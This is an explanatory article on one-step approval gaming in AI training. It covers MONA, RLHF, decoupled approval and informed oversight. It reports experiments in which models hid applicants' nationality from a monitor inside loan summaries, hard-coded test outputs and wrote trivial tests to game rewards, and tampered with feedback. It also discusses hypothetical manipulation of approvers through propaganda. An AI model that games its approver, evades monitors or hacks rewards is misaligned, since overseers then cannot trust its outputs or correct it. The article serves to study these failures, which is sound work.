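# Gaming the approver within a single step

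## Myopic training, approval and the one-step problem

One-step approval gaming is a failure of AI training in which a system learns to take single actions that look better to whoever scores them than they are. The simplest case is a confident wrong answer. For example, a user might ask a chatbot which of two common painkillers is safe to take with a blood thinner. The chatbot confidently names the wrong one and gives a plausible reason, and the person scoring the answer, who knows no pharmacology, gives it nine out of ten. Training on that one answer and its score then makes similar answers more likely.

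The approver is the source of the score. It may be a person, a learned model of people's ratings or another AI system acting as judge, and much of the literature calls it the "overseer". The approver's score for an action a in a situation s is its approval, A(s,a). The score that a well-informed approver would give after full consideration is the action's value on reflection, V(s,a), and the difference e(s,a) = A(s,a) − V(s,a) is the approval error. The painkiller answer scored nine, so if a pharmacist with plenty of time would have given it a two, its approval error is seven. V is simple to define but hard to obtain. If the trainers had had the pharmacist's score, they would have used it instead of the nine.

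A larger worry than gaming within a single step is that an agent working over many steps can earn high scores through long plans, where early moves set up later ones, for instance by disabling a check on its work. Myopic training, a proposed remedy, reinforces each action only for its immediate reward. This removes the training incentive for such plans, but it doesn't prevent gaming within a single step, such as the painkiller answer.

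### Rewards now and rewards later

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions in each situation. After an action it receives a numerical reward, and the sum of the rewards over an episode is the return. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The situation is the current temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random, and over many episodes its policy shifts towards the actions that brought more reward.

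Ordinary reinforcement learning counts later rewards in an action's favour. In situation s it looks for the action that maximizes

r(s,a) + expected value of [γ·r(s₁,a₁) + γ²·r(s₂,a₂) + …]

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations that follow, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards weigh. Myopic training keeps only the term r(s,a), which amounts to setting γ to 0.

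Suppose the room is at 65°F and the heater adds one degree per step. The first two steps of heating earn nothing, because the reward arrives only at 68. Under the ordinary objective, switching the heater on gets credit for that later reward. Under the myopic objective, "on" and "off" both earn zero, so the thermostat never learns to heat a cold room, and pure myopia is safe here mainly because the thermostat doesn't work.

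Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, put the missing foresight into the score. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the method, which comes from Google DeepMind, trains the agent to choose

the action a that maximizes r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)

Here r^I is the action's instantaneous reward, and r^A is the non-myopic approval, the approver's estimate of how much the action has improved the prospects for the rest of the task. An engineer who knows that rooms warm slowly would give "on" a high r^A at 65°F, and the thermostat would learn to heat the room even though it is trained to maximize only the current step's reward. In practice the two terms are often combined into a single number, which is A(s,a) when a judge supplies all of it.

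An agent trained this way can still perform well. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if r^A equals the expected future return under an optimal policy, the action MONA picks is optimal, because r^I + r^A is then what ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes. They also consider an r^A equal to the return expected if a merely competent expert took over after the present action. The agent then chooses the best present action given how the expert would continue, and by a standard result on policy improvement, the policy it learns earns at least as much as the expert's. Both proofs assume that the approver forecasts these returns correctly, which a real approver does not do.

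The one restriction on r^A, which the method depends on, is that the approver must judge how promising the action looks without waiting to see how it turned out. In the blog post *MONA*, which shares the paper's short title, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish foresight that enters through the reward, where a person has predicted that an action will be useful, from foresight that enters through optimization, where the algorithm discovers which actions lead to high reward. If the approver scores outcomes, the reward again reinforces strategies that the algorithm discovered through optimization.

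An experiment with loan applications shows a model gaming its approver within a single step. A language model first rewrites an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it based only on the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct decision, while cash flow predicts it 70% of the time, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Ordinary training produced a model that conveyed nationality without the monitor detecting it, partly through the tone of its summaries, and scored nearly perfectly. With MONA, the model scored about 70%, the accuracy possible from cash flow alone. The researchers then let a separate, frozen model complete the episode and used its result as the approval score. The agent again learned to hide signals in its summaries, slanting them so that the frozen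 model would pick up the nationality, even though the optimization was still myopic.

### One undesired action, or a strategy

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the system's designer would not want if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, the policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward. In multi-step reward hacking, it follows an undesired strategy that achieves a high return, and at least two of the steps were needed together and none of them was enough alone. They define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or when the environment responds with something the agent could react to, so a step can be as short as one click or as long as a whole program.

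Their programming experiment contains an example of each. An agent receives a problem in English and writes ten test cases. A second model scores these tests for validity and correctness, but ignores whether they cover the difficult cases. The agent then writes code, and its reward depends on how many of its own tests the code passes. The multi-step hack is to write tests that are correct but very easy, then shallow code that passes them. Easy tests gain little by themselves, and shallow code would fail a demanding test suite, but together they earn a high reward. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned this hack. Over ten runs per method, they earned higher measured returns than the MONA agents and did worse on good-quality held-out tests, although both methods received the same scores. The researchers prompted the agent to act as a bad programmer, since it was otherwise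 too good at these problems to have room for improvement. They believe that this affected exploration in subtle ways.

The single-step hack happens in the coding turn, where the agent can write a function that recognizes each test case and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. This needs no preparation, and Farquhar and colleagues saw their agent do it in some cases. A penalty on long code, not myopia, kept the hack from increasing the agent's reward, since a long chain of special cases takes up space.

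In that example the agent exploits a test suite. When the reward is an approver's judgement, a single-step hack is a case of one-step approval gaming. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, in which a chatbot picks the response that matches the user's beliefs over the truthful one.

There is fairly good evidence from small environments that myopic training removes multi-step hacks. Camera Dropbox, the third environment in the paper, is a grid on which an agent should push one block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a block go in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera's view can collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reanalysed the released data for a neural-network version of this task and found hacking in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA. Those MONA agents had an approver with perfect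 foresight. When Heath replaced it with simple classifiers trained on examples, his best run again showed no hacking, but the agent did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with the perfect approver. The lack of hacking in that run is weak evidence, because the runs were short and mostly unrepeated and, as Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The drop in intended behaviour does suggest that much of MONA's performance comes from the approver.

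### Why accept the trade

Farquhar and colleagues say explicitly that MONA does not solve single-step reward hacking. They accept this limitation because they expect undesired single actions to be easier to detect and prevent than undesired strategies, and also less dangerous, since designers can keep each step small enough to limit what it can do. They call the detection point a pragmatic argument. For it to hold, designers must shrink each step to the largest unit they can evaluate accurately. For hacks within that unit, they recommend other methods, especially scalable oversight, a family of techniques that help approvers judge work they could not judge unaided.

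Training with MONA also reduces performance. In 2016, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move that top players at first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An approver who scores moves by how promising they look would have given it a low score, and a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advised in 2025 against training the systems of the day with MONA, both for this reason and because they thought developers could still notice and patch reward hacking. They meant MONA for agents whose strategies people can no longer follow.

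The method removes the incentive that training gives for multi-step hacks, but they can still occur. An agent might stumble into one because each step happens to look good, or pursue one because of goals it acquired in some other way.

### Where the idea came from

Training on people's judgements of single actions is older than the safety argument for it. In TAMER, a method from 2008, people scored an agent's actions one at a time. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action they expect a human overseer would rate most highly after long consideration. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, argued that because approval already takes an action's long-term effects into account, the algorithm should maximize it myopically, with γ set to 0. They wanted to prevent an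 agent from corrupting its feedback, say by pressing a button that raises every score. They had the agent learn from approval of a second action, drawn independently of the one it carried out, so the raised scores no longer favoured pressing the button. This addresses tampering with the feedback, but their proofs assume that the user knows the environment well enough to approve accurately, which does not hold for the painkiller answer.

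Process supervision, which researchers applied to mathematical reasoning in 2022 and 2023, scores the individual steps of a solution, whereas earlier practice scored only the final answer. It is easily confused with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues, who published the MONA paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, say that process supervision often leaves the usual optimization in place. Later rewards still flow back to earlier steps, so the agent learns a process that both looks good and achieves a high final score. The ordinary agents in their experiments also had step-level scores and still hacked their rewards. In the discussion under the blog post, one of the MONA authors treats what the feedback evaluates and whether later rewards affect earlier steps as two nearly separate choices. He traces the idea to Christiano, partly by way of Jonathan Uesato, and says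 MONA contributed a more rigorous statement of it and the experiments.

### Chatbot training as a one-step case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique OpenAI credited for the first ChatGPT, is a widely used form of myopic training on approval that predates MONA by years. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

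In the standard version each episode is a single exchange. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes a "bandit environment", meaning a problem with only one decision. A customer's prompt comes in, the model responds, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Lambert points out that the response does not determine the next prompt, which comes from a fixed dataset. With prompt x and response y, the model maximizes the expected value of the reward model's score r(x,y), usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Apart from that penalty, this is the myopic objective with x in place of s, y in place of a, and a reward model as approver.

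RLHF resembles myopic training, although its implementations usually set the discount factor γ to 1, which looks like the opposite of myopia. That γ applies only to the tokens, or word fragments, within one response, and it lets every token share in the score of the whole response. The sum doesn't include rewards from later exchanges.

RLHF and MONA differ in what the score should contain. A rater who compares two chatbot replies mostly judges the replies themselves, whereas an approver in MONA also forecasts how useful an action will be to the rest of a long task, and may not check that forecast against the outcome. RLHF also stops resembling MONA when developers train a model over several turns and let rewards from late turns count towards early ones, which, as Lambert notes, gives RLHF a longer horizon. The two remain alike when RLHF trains on single responses, so a chatbot that learned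 flattery from that training learned it without any incentive to look past its next reply.

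## Why a one-step objective still rewards fooling the approver

By the definition of approval error, an action's approval is its value on reflection plus the amount by which the approver overrates it:

A(s,a) = V(s,a) + e(s,a)

Myopic training optimizes for the action with the highest score, A. It drops all later rewards from the objective, but the value V and the error e are both part of the immediate reward, and a point of error raises the score as much as a point of value.

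Suppose a chatbot can give one of two answers to a question, and scores run from 0 to 1. The sound answer has a V of 0.8, and the approver judges it correctly, so its A is also 0.8. The flawed answer has a V of 0.3, but it is persuasive, and the approver gives it an A of 0.9, so its approval error is 0.6. One-step training picks the flawed answer because its A is higher, and the user loses 0.5 in value compared with the sound answer.

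The flawed answer wins because the approver's errors favor it by 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it lacks in value. An approver who overrated both answers by the same amount would still rank them correctly, so only errors that differ between actions can do harm.

With many candidate answers, even an approver who is right on average will tend to overrate the highest-scoring one. Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed across answers, with the same standard deviation, and e averages zero. Among answers that score 0.2 above average, the expected error is 0.1, half of the excess. In general, error makes up a share σₑ²/(σᵥ² + σₑ²) of the excess, where σᵥ and σₑ are the standard deviations of value and error. If σₑ is twice σᵥ, that share is four fifths. The rest is real value, which is why training on approval works at all. The two-answer example is a bad case because the action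 with the largest error also has low value.

### Reinforcement without intent

The chatbot can learn to fool the approver without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose that at the start of training it gives the flawed answer half the time and the sound answer half the time, so its average approval is 0.85. A typical training algorithm makes answers more likely if they score above the average and less likely if they score below it. The flawed answer scores 0.05 above the average and the sound one 0.05 below, so the chatbot shifts towards the flawed answer until it gives it nearly every time. Average approval rises from 0.85 to 0.9 while average value falls from 0.55 to 0.3, so a developer who tracks only approval would think the model was improving.

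The update depends on the score and on how likely the answer was, but not on the reason for the score. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) describe the result as a perverse incentive: training a model to maximize human feedback favours manipulating or deceiving users who are vulnerable to such tactics.

Reinforcement can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so summaries that mentioned the applicant's nationality earned extra reward. The agents under ordinary training still didn't mention it openly. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject, which shaped what it explored. An approver's errors can therefore go unexploited for some time, but only because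 the agent hasn't yet tried the actions that would exploit them.

### The incentive that Theorem 3.1 leaves in place

Farquhar and colleagues formalize the argument with causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for actions, states and rewards, and arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a node if it could get more reward by controlling that node directly. They use a test from earlier work, under which the diagram allows a control incentive over a node X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the agent's decision, through X, to a reward that the agent maximizes.

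Under ordinary reinforcement learning the agent maximizes its later rewards too. For an action aᵢ and any later step j, the diagram contains the path

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

where sᵢ is the state that the action affects at once. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and every later reward. This is the incentive behind obstructing a camera now in order to score twice afterwards.

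Under MONA only two short paths lead to anything the agent maximizes:

aᵢ → sᵢ → r^I and aᵢ → sᵢ → r^A

The objective doesn't include later rewards, and nothing in it depends on them, so the incentives over sᵢ₊₁ and everything after it disappear (Theorem 3.1). The theorem also shows that the agent keeps a control incentive over sᵢ, the instantaneous reward r^I and the approval r^A.

Approval is a single node in this diagram. An agent can raise it by doing something better or by doing something that merely looks better, and the theorem does not distinguish between the two. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a MONA agent still has an incentive to manipulate the source of its approval, for instance by making a human rater think that an action will turn out well. The theorem concerns only which paths exist, so it does not show how strong this incentive is. Its strength depends on how much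 e varies among the actions the agent can find.

### The test-driven development environment

The programming experiment shows both a one-step hack and the multi-step hack that MONA was built to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues started from a public collection of simple Python problems, cleaned and extended it to 1,149 problems, and trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model on 649 of them. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash judged the ten tests the model wrote for each problem. A test scored 1 point if it was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 otherwise, and the average score made up most of the reward for the test-writing step. The reward for the code was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character.

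On a problem that asked for a sorted list, the MONA agent sorted the list. After about 500 steps, the ordinarily trained model instead wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

The one-step hack is to hard-code the expected test outputs, which works even against ten good tests. The resulting code passes every test but is useless on any other input, so almost all of its score is error, as the term is used here.

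The length penalty sharply reduces the reward for this hack. Handling ten tests separately might take 400 characters and lose 0.8 out of a maximum reward of 1, while a function that sorts a list needs about 40 characters and loses 0.08. David Lindner, a MONA co-author, told Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, that for some reason the hack appeared more often under ordinary training than under MONA.

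A penalty like this works when the undesired action has a visible marker that good actions lack. Code length is only a rough marker. The researchers report that typical answers lost 0.2 to 1.0 to the penalty, which corresponds to 100 to 500 characters, so some honest solutions must have been about as long as a list of special cases. The penalty also favors any shortcut that makes the code shorter. Returning the list unsorted removes eight characters, which reduces the penalty by 0.016, and Farquhar and colleagues think the penalty probably strengthened the multi-step hack for this reason.

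Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests, since they should earn as much as comprehensive ones if the judge scores only validity and correctness. Lindner answered that the judge, although instructed to look at correctness, probably gave somewhat higher scores to more comprehensive tests. His team had not tried rewarding correctness alone, but he expected that the agent would then keep its initial habits, since nothing would push it away from them. Filan was less sure, because trivial tests are the shortest and simplest to write.

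If Lindner is right about the judge, MONA's good result in that step depended both on myopia removing the later reward for easy tests and on the judge happening to rank better tests higher. A judge whose errors favoured easy tests would have trained the agent to write them, even with a one-step objective.

### Corrupting the score and misleading the approver

So far the approver's score has reached the learning algorithm unchanged. It may not. An agent might alter the number after the approver has given it, for instance by interfering with the device that stores it. If c is the amount added on the way, the algorithm receives

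V(s,a) + e(s,a) + c

Here e is a mistake in the approver's judgement, such as rating a wrong answer highly because it is persuasive, and c is a corruption of the feedback channel, such as pressing a button that raises every score.

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, addresses c. The agent takes one action, a, but learns only from the approval of another action, k, which it samples independently from the same policy.

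Suppose that pressing a button adds 5 to the next score, whatever the approver is scoring. In ordinary approval training, the extra 5 goes to the action of pressing the button, so the agent becomes more likely to press it. Under decoupled approval, the extra 5 goes to whichever action the agent happened to ask about. Over many rounds, each possible query receives the bonus in proportion to how often it comes up, so the bonus favours none of them.

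The proof takes one line. Write g(k) for the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make k more likely. The average update is then

average of (A(s,k) + c)·g(k) = average of A(s,k)·g(k) + (average of c)·(average of g(k))

The last term splits into two averages because c depends on the action the agent carried out, and the agent drew k independently of that action. The average of g(k) over the policy's own choices is zero because the probabilities must sum to one. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update, and the agent learns as if the channel were uncorrupted. For this result, Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same amount whatever the query, and they note that many realistic forms of corruption don't fit that assumption.

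The same step fails for e, the approver's misjudgement of k, because e depends on k. The average of e(s,k)·g(k) therefore does not split into separate averages, and it does not vanish. When the agent asks about the two answers, the approver still gives the persuasive flawed one 0.9 and the sound one 0.8. Decoupling preserves the differences between the approver's scores, including mistaken ones. A chatbot's approver also has to read an answer to score it, so they are exposed to its persuasion even if the chatbot never sends it to a user.

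Decoupling reduced the problem it addresses, feedback tampering, in experiments by Uesato and colleagues. Their agents had to gather apples and unlock a door in a three-dimensional world. The distance between two blocks in that world encoded the feedback score, so an agent could change its score by pushing the blocks. Agents under standard reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes. With one common training algorithm, switching to approval feedback and setting γ to 0 lowered the rate to 18%, and decoupling lowered it to 6%. An agent whose true reward arrived by a secure route also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, presumably by accident, since it had nothing to gain.

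The agents that were myopic but not decoupled tampered when their usual route took them past the blocks. They took opportunities that gave an immediate reward but did not try to create new ones, as one would expect from Theorem 3.1. The approver was a neural network that the researchers trained on the true rewards to satisfy their assumption of accurate approval. The results therefore support decoupling as a defence against a corrupted channel, but they give no evidence about an approver who can be misled.

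### Being fooled now about the future

MONA requires the approver to forecast, which creates another risk. Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, argued in 2020 that an approver who imagines the future in enough detail can be fooled by it before it happens.

In his example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. This restriction is meant to stop it from manipulating its approver, on the assumption that a single paragraph is too short to do so. The agent plans a book that would sell well and also contain pro-AI propaganda. To score the opening paragraph, the approver predicts the rest of the book, and so in effect reads the propaganda. The propaganda sways the approver somewhat, so the opening gets a slightly higher score than it should. Training on that single score reinforces a long manipulative plan, without any later reward.

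An approver might mark the book down for containing propaganda, but Ngo argues that the approver would have to work through the propaganda to tell whether it is part of what makes the book a bestseller. A vaguer forecast would be safer, but he doubts that it would be good enough. An approver who trains an agent to build a rocket has to see the point of particular nuts and bolts long before launch, and Ngo thinks that someone who can foresee that much can probably also foresee a manipulative text well enough to be moved by it. He considers it possible but unlikely that manipulation depends on finer details than engineering does, in which case a forecast could be detailed enough to evaluate the rocket but too vague for the propaganda to affect the approver.

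Filan put a version of this argument to Lindner, saying that people can in a sense be "reward hacked in our heads". In his example, the approver can be fooled without being persuaded by the propaganda, just by foreseeing that the book will sell and overlooking why.

Lindner accepted that such a policy could be optimal under myopic training, but he argued that training was unlikely to reach it. Training changes a model in small steps, and each step has to raise the score. He thinks the opposing argument starts with a model that already plans far ahead and works against its approver. An ordinary model that tries the opening moves of such a plan will usually produce something that looks odd for the task. An approver who can't see the point of a move will score it below a sensible one, even without recognizing the danger.

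Filan then tried to construct a case where the small steps do lead there. An AI makes chemicals and by chance produces one that is mildly intoxicating. The approver imagines taking it, foresees feeling pleasantly woozy and giving a thumbs up, and concludes that the AI is on the right track. A slightly stronger chemical would earn slightly more approval, so every step raises the score without anyone having planned it. Filan called the story unrealistic. Lindner did not object to its logic but faulted the approval signal, since the approver was scoring a predicted outcome that they would not endorse on reflection.

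They agreed that the danger comes from an approver who can tell that a move will lead to a high later score but not that the route to it is bad. An approver who doesn't foresee the score has no reason to approve the move, and neither does one who foresees both the score and the bad route. Lindner thinks the dangerous kind of approver is rare, because they would have to be very good at predicting the future yet unable to see how it comes about.

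It may be less rare than that. Filan gave the example of an AI that sets up another optimizer, such as a computer program or a company. The approver can check that the optimizer has the right goal and can reasonably expect it to achieve that goal, without knowing how. People are in this position whenever they delegate. Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar failure with a prediction market, which an approver might use to get better forecasts. In the loan task, traders could notice that a summary secretly conveys nationality, correctly bet on a high reward, and never mention the problem. The approver would then reward the hidden signal without knowing it existed.

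Both men argued from imagined cases. Lindner's point about small steps is a good reason to doubt that myopic training will often produce an elaborate scheme like the novelist's. It doesn't apply to the two-answer example at the start of this section, because the flawed answer there scores higher immediately and training can find it without a plan.

How far Ngo's argument applies also depends on what the approver is asked to imagine. In the most cautious setup that Farquhar and colleagues describe, approvers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve an action only if it would help them do so. The approver of the novel would then ask whether the opening paragraph is a good start for a book they would write themselves, so their forecast would not include the agent's propaganda. This limits the agent to plans that the approver could complete, but the approver can still overrate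 the paragraph.

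## Approval on reflection and the approval an agent is actually trained on

MONA descends from a proposal that assumed a far better approver than any developer has. Paul Christiano's 2014 essay on approval-directed agents survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, on a website for writing about AI alignment. In it, an agent called Arthur takes the action it expects Hugh, its human overseer, would rate highest "if he considered it at length". In the notation used so far, Arthur chooses

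the action a that maximizes the expected value of V(s,a)

so the score that counts is the action's value on reflection.

Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so Christiano could allow him hours per decision, powerful computers, a staff of assistants or the benefit of hindsight, and one Hugh could oversee many Arthurs. The drawback is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both of them. In chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best moves. Christiano hoped to recover much of this loss by having Hugh judge smaller decisions, such as which line of play to examine next. If Arthur makes billions of these decisions a second, and each gets its own hours of hypothetical thought, the whole system could be much smarter than Hugh.

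Even an ideal approver needs a sensible rating scale. Suppose Arthur can drive over a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, or take a detour, and believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the better option and 0 to the other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. One of Christiano's fixes is to make the ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. If a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse 0 and a detour always 0.999, Arthur takes the detour.

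### From a hypothetical rating to a training label

To build Arthur, a designer needs a way for a computer to estimate Hugh's hypothetical rating. In the easiest case Christiano considers, a question-answering system already understands English, and the designer asks it what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. In the hardest case, the system has only examples of Hugh's ratings and must predict the rest. Christiano was least comfortable with this case and didn't want to rely on it where the stakes were high. It is also the closest to how developers now train chatbots.

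The ratings in such a dataset differ from value on reflection for several reasons, which the painkiller answer can illustrate. The rater gave it nine out of ten and a pharmacist would have given it two. Suppose that a reward model stands in for the rater and predicts 9.5, and that the rater would have dropped to six after an afternoon's thought but without a reference book. The approval error is then

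9.5 − 2 = (9.5 − 9) + (9 − 6) + (6 − 2)

The reward model's mistake accounts for 0.5, the rater's haste for 3 and missing knowledge for 4. The answer's influence on the rater isn't counted separately because it acts through the others. The chatbot's plausible reason is part of why the hurried rater gave a nine, and it may also have raised the six.

Making the approver hypothetical doesn't remove this influence. One reader of Christiano's essay imagined an Arthur that simulates Hugh and shows him a description of every possible action. Arthur would then find a description that brainwashes the simulated Hugh into approving. Someone replied that such an action does damage only when it is described to Hugh, not when Arthur carries it out. That makes the action less dangerous, but Arthur has still chosen it for a bad reason.

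Christiano expected most mistakes about approval to be mild. He argued that if Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would behave half-heartedly and Hugh would soon notice. This is plausible if apathy makes all of Hugh's ratings equally imprecise. But if an apathetic Hugh tends to favour confident answers, training on his ratings produces a confident agent, and he is less likely to notice the problem.

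Christiano saw that Hugh might overrate actions he doesn't understand, and that an agent maximizing approval might find those actions. His remedy was to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that Arthur would look for Hugh's mistakes only if Hugh approved of looking. Another reader objected that this only moves the errors to the steps of reasoning, which Hugh now has to rate and can also misjudge. The remedy also offers little protection when developers score only the finished answer, because then nobody rates the steps.

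### The informed oversight problem

An approver can be more capable than the agent and still lack a fact that the agent has. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem, and his standard example is plagiarism. In Saunders's retelling, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, an agent has a library to work from and must write an original analysis. The approver may be a better writer than the agent but hasn't read every book in the library, so they give an original analysis and a copied one of the same quality the same score, and training rewards both. If the agent can copy from someone who writes better than it does, the copied analysis scores higher.

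Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition under which the problem goes away: the approver's score must be an efficient estimate of the true value relative to the agent. "Efficient" has roughly the meaning it has for a stock market, where a price is efficient if traders can't predict which way it is wrong. For every action a, that requires

expected value of e(s,a), given everything the agent knows, = 0

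The expected approval of each action then equals its expected value on reflection, so an agent that maximizes one also maximizes the other. This holds even if the approver makes mistakes, as long as the agent can't predict where they will be. It fails when an agent has copied a passage, because the agent knows which passage it copied and can therefore predict exactly where the approver will make a mistake.

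*Informed oversight*, an attempted solution discussed in the article's LessWrong version, is to show the approver the agent's thought processes as well as its action. The approver could then use everything the agent knows, but only if the agent is built in a way that lets them interpret its thinking. An explanation from the agent would be easier to read, but the evidence about the agent would then come from the agent itself.

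Saunders takes a different approach, which assumes that designers can describe a set of possible advice containing at least one piece that would expose the concealment. In the library, the set might be all tips of the form "compare it with this book". A tip drawn at random would rarely name the right book. If one tip in a million exposes the copying, the penalty for getting caught must be more than a million times what the agent gains by copying to deter it. Saunders lists estimating the chance of detection as a problem he hasn't solved in general.

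### Why a slightly more capable approver might suffice

Christiano is optimistic partly because his approver has so little to judge. Anyone who gives an agent a goal must be sure that the goal stays good however far the agent pursues it, which could mean evaluating the whole future. The approver judges only the next action and can correct the agent when it goes wrong, so the approver needs to stay ahead of the current agent at each stage, but not of every future agent. A human could start with a weak agent and use it to help evaluate a somewhat stronger one, so that the approver and the agent improve together.

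In a later essay on Arbital he asks for even less: the human need only be "within striking distance" of the agent. He thinks it would be fine if a person took days to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds. The person could use other AI systems or delegate the evaluation to someone they trust. He also argues that an agent with a slightly wrong idea of what its user wants will still tend to ask the user and avoid manipulating them, and that these habits will correct the remaining error over time.

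It is not enough for the approver to be more capable than the agent overall, as the plagiarism example shows. In later online discussion of informed oversight, one participant said that the approver must also know every particular thing the agent knows. Training makes this hard because it gives the agent skills and facts that nobody wrote down. The approver can look at the same data but may not learn the same things from it.

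Another participant pointed out that being smarter than the agent may not be enough to keep the approver from being fooled. A smarter approver who can see some of the agent's thinking has a good chance of catching it planning to fool them. But the agent may have no such plan. It might be thinking about something unrelated that happens to trigger a flaw in the approver's judgement, because training rewarded it for thinking that way. Training tries a great many answers, so it may find such flaws even if the agent never looks for them.

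### Does the agent search for the grader's mistakes?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to building any agent that aims at an evaluator's output. He calls such agents grader-optimizers and includes approval-directed agents, whose grader is an idealized version of human approval.

In Turner's running example, two agents are supposed to make diamonds. One wants diamonds, and compares plans by predicting how many diamonds they will produce. The other wants a high score from a diamond-grader. Training has rewarded the second agent for whatever raised the grader's output, so the plans it considers will include studying how the grader works. The first agent might stumble on a plan that fools its own predictions, but it has never gained anything by looking for one. On Turner's view, the second agent uses its full ability to exploit the grader that is supposed to keep it in check,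 and making the agent more capable makes this worse.

Rohin Shah, senior author of the MONA paper, replied that both agents choose plans using the output of a predictive model, and both go wrong where the model is wrong. A grader that considers the whole plan can also give a low score to the plan "find a way to trick the grader". Turner's conclusion would then depend on the grader being very bad at noticing tricks, which he hadn't shown. Shah also asked how training would produce an agent that wants diamonds rather than something close to them.

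Turner and Shah didn't settle the matter, and Turner admitted that he had no satisfactory definition of a grader-optimizer. In his summary of their views, he thought it was extremely hard to get good results from such an agent, and he took Shah to think it was very hard. He summarized both their views on getting good results from agents with values of their own as "hard".

Turner's description fits Christiano's Arthur better than it fits a chatbot trained with RLHF. Arthur compares ratings by design, whereas a chatbot may never represent its approver. But an agent can game approval in one step without doing any searching itself, because training can do the search. Shah's reply is also weaker here. A grader can reject a visible plan to trick it, but the painkiller answer contains no plan, only a wrong fact and a plausible reason.

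### Can an agent predict approval safely?

In a comment on his later essay, Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky. An agent that tries to predict human approval might generalize wrongly from its examples and conclude that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, using an inferred notion of utility that is slightly wrong. It might then do something irreversible, such as killing its users, because that maximizes the inferred utility.

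Christiano was "not impressed". He said that a person would find this a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, so the only question is how hard it would be for a machine to notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain. He thought it fairly easy to predict that people don't generally endorse actions that leave them dead.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, accepted the argument for actions that resemble human ones. If an agent draws its actions from something like the human range, an action near a good one is probably good too. An agent that searches for the highest predicted rating may leave that range and choose an action where the prediction is most wrong. Replacing A with a prediction of V therefore doesn't remove the selection effect described earlier, which now acts on the agent's prediction errors instead of the approver's errors.

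Christiano's reply works well for errors as large as the one Yudkowsky describes, but much less well for one-step gaming, which mostly exploits small errors. A predictor can be certain that people object to being killed and still be wrong about which medical answer they would endorse after checking.

### Giving the approver more time

More deliberation reduces the part of the error that comes from haste, which is three of the 7.5 points in the painkiller example. It doesn't reduce the four points that come from not knowing pharmacology, unless the approver can use the extra time to look things up. Similarly, spending a week rereading a plagiarized analysis doesn't help an approver find the book it was copied from.

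Rating on reflection also takes a lot of time when people actually have to do it. A dataset of 100,000 ratings at three hours each would take 300,000 hours, or about 150 people working for a year. Developers could collect a few careful ratings and train a model to predict the rest, but with fewer examples the model would be more likely to make errors. Christiano suggested that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult the real Hugh even when Arthur knows the answer, so that Arthur will also ask when it only thinks it knows.

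Christiano worried that very long reflection might change the thinker's priorities or convince them that they were living in a simulation. He preferred to define approval as what someone would say after thinking for a few hours at their desk, since this stays close to ordinary judgement and is easier to predict. Thinking longer about an action's consequences also exposes the approver for longer to whatever might sway them, which is the danger in Ngo's example of the novel.

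### Showing the approver what happened

An approver who sees how an action turned out doesn't need to forecast its outcome. *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) targets one-step gaming directly by showing raters a simulated outcome before they give feedback.

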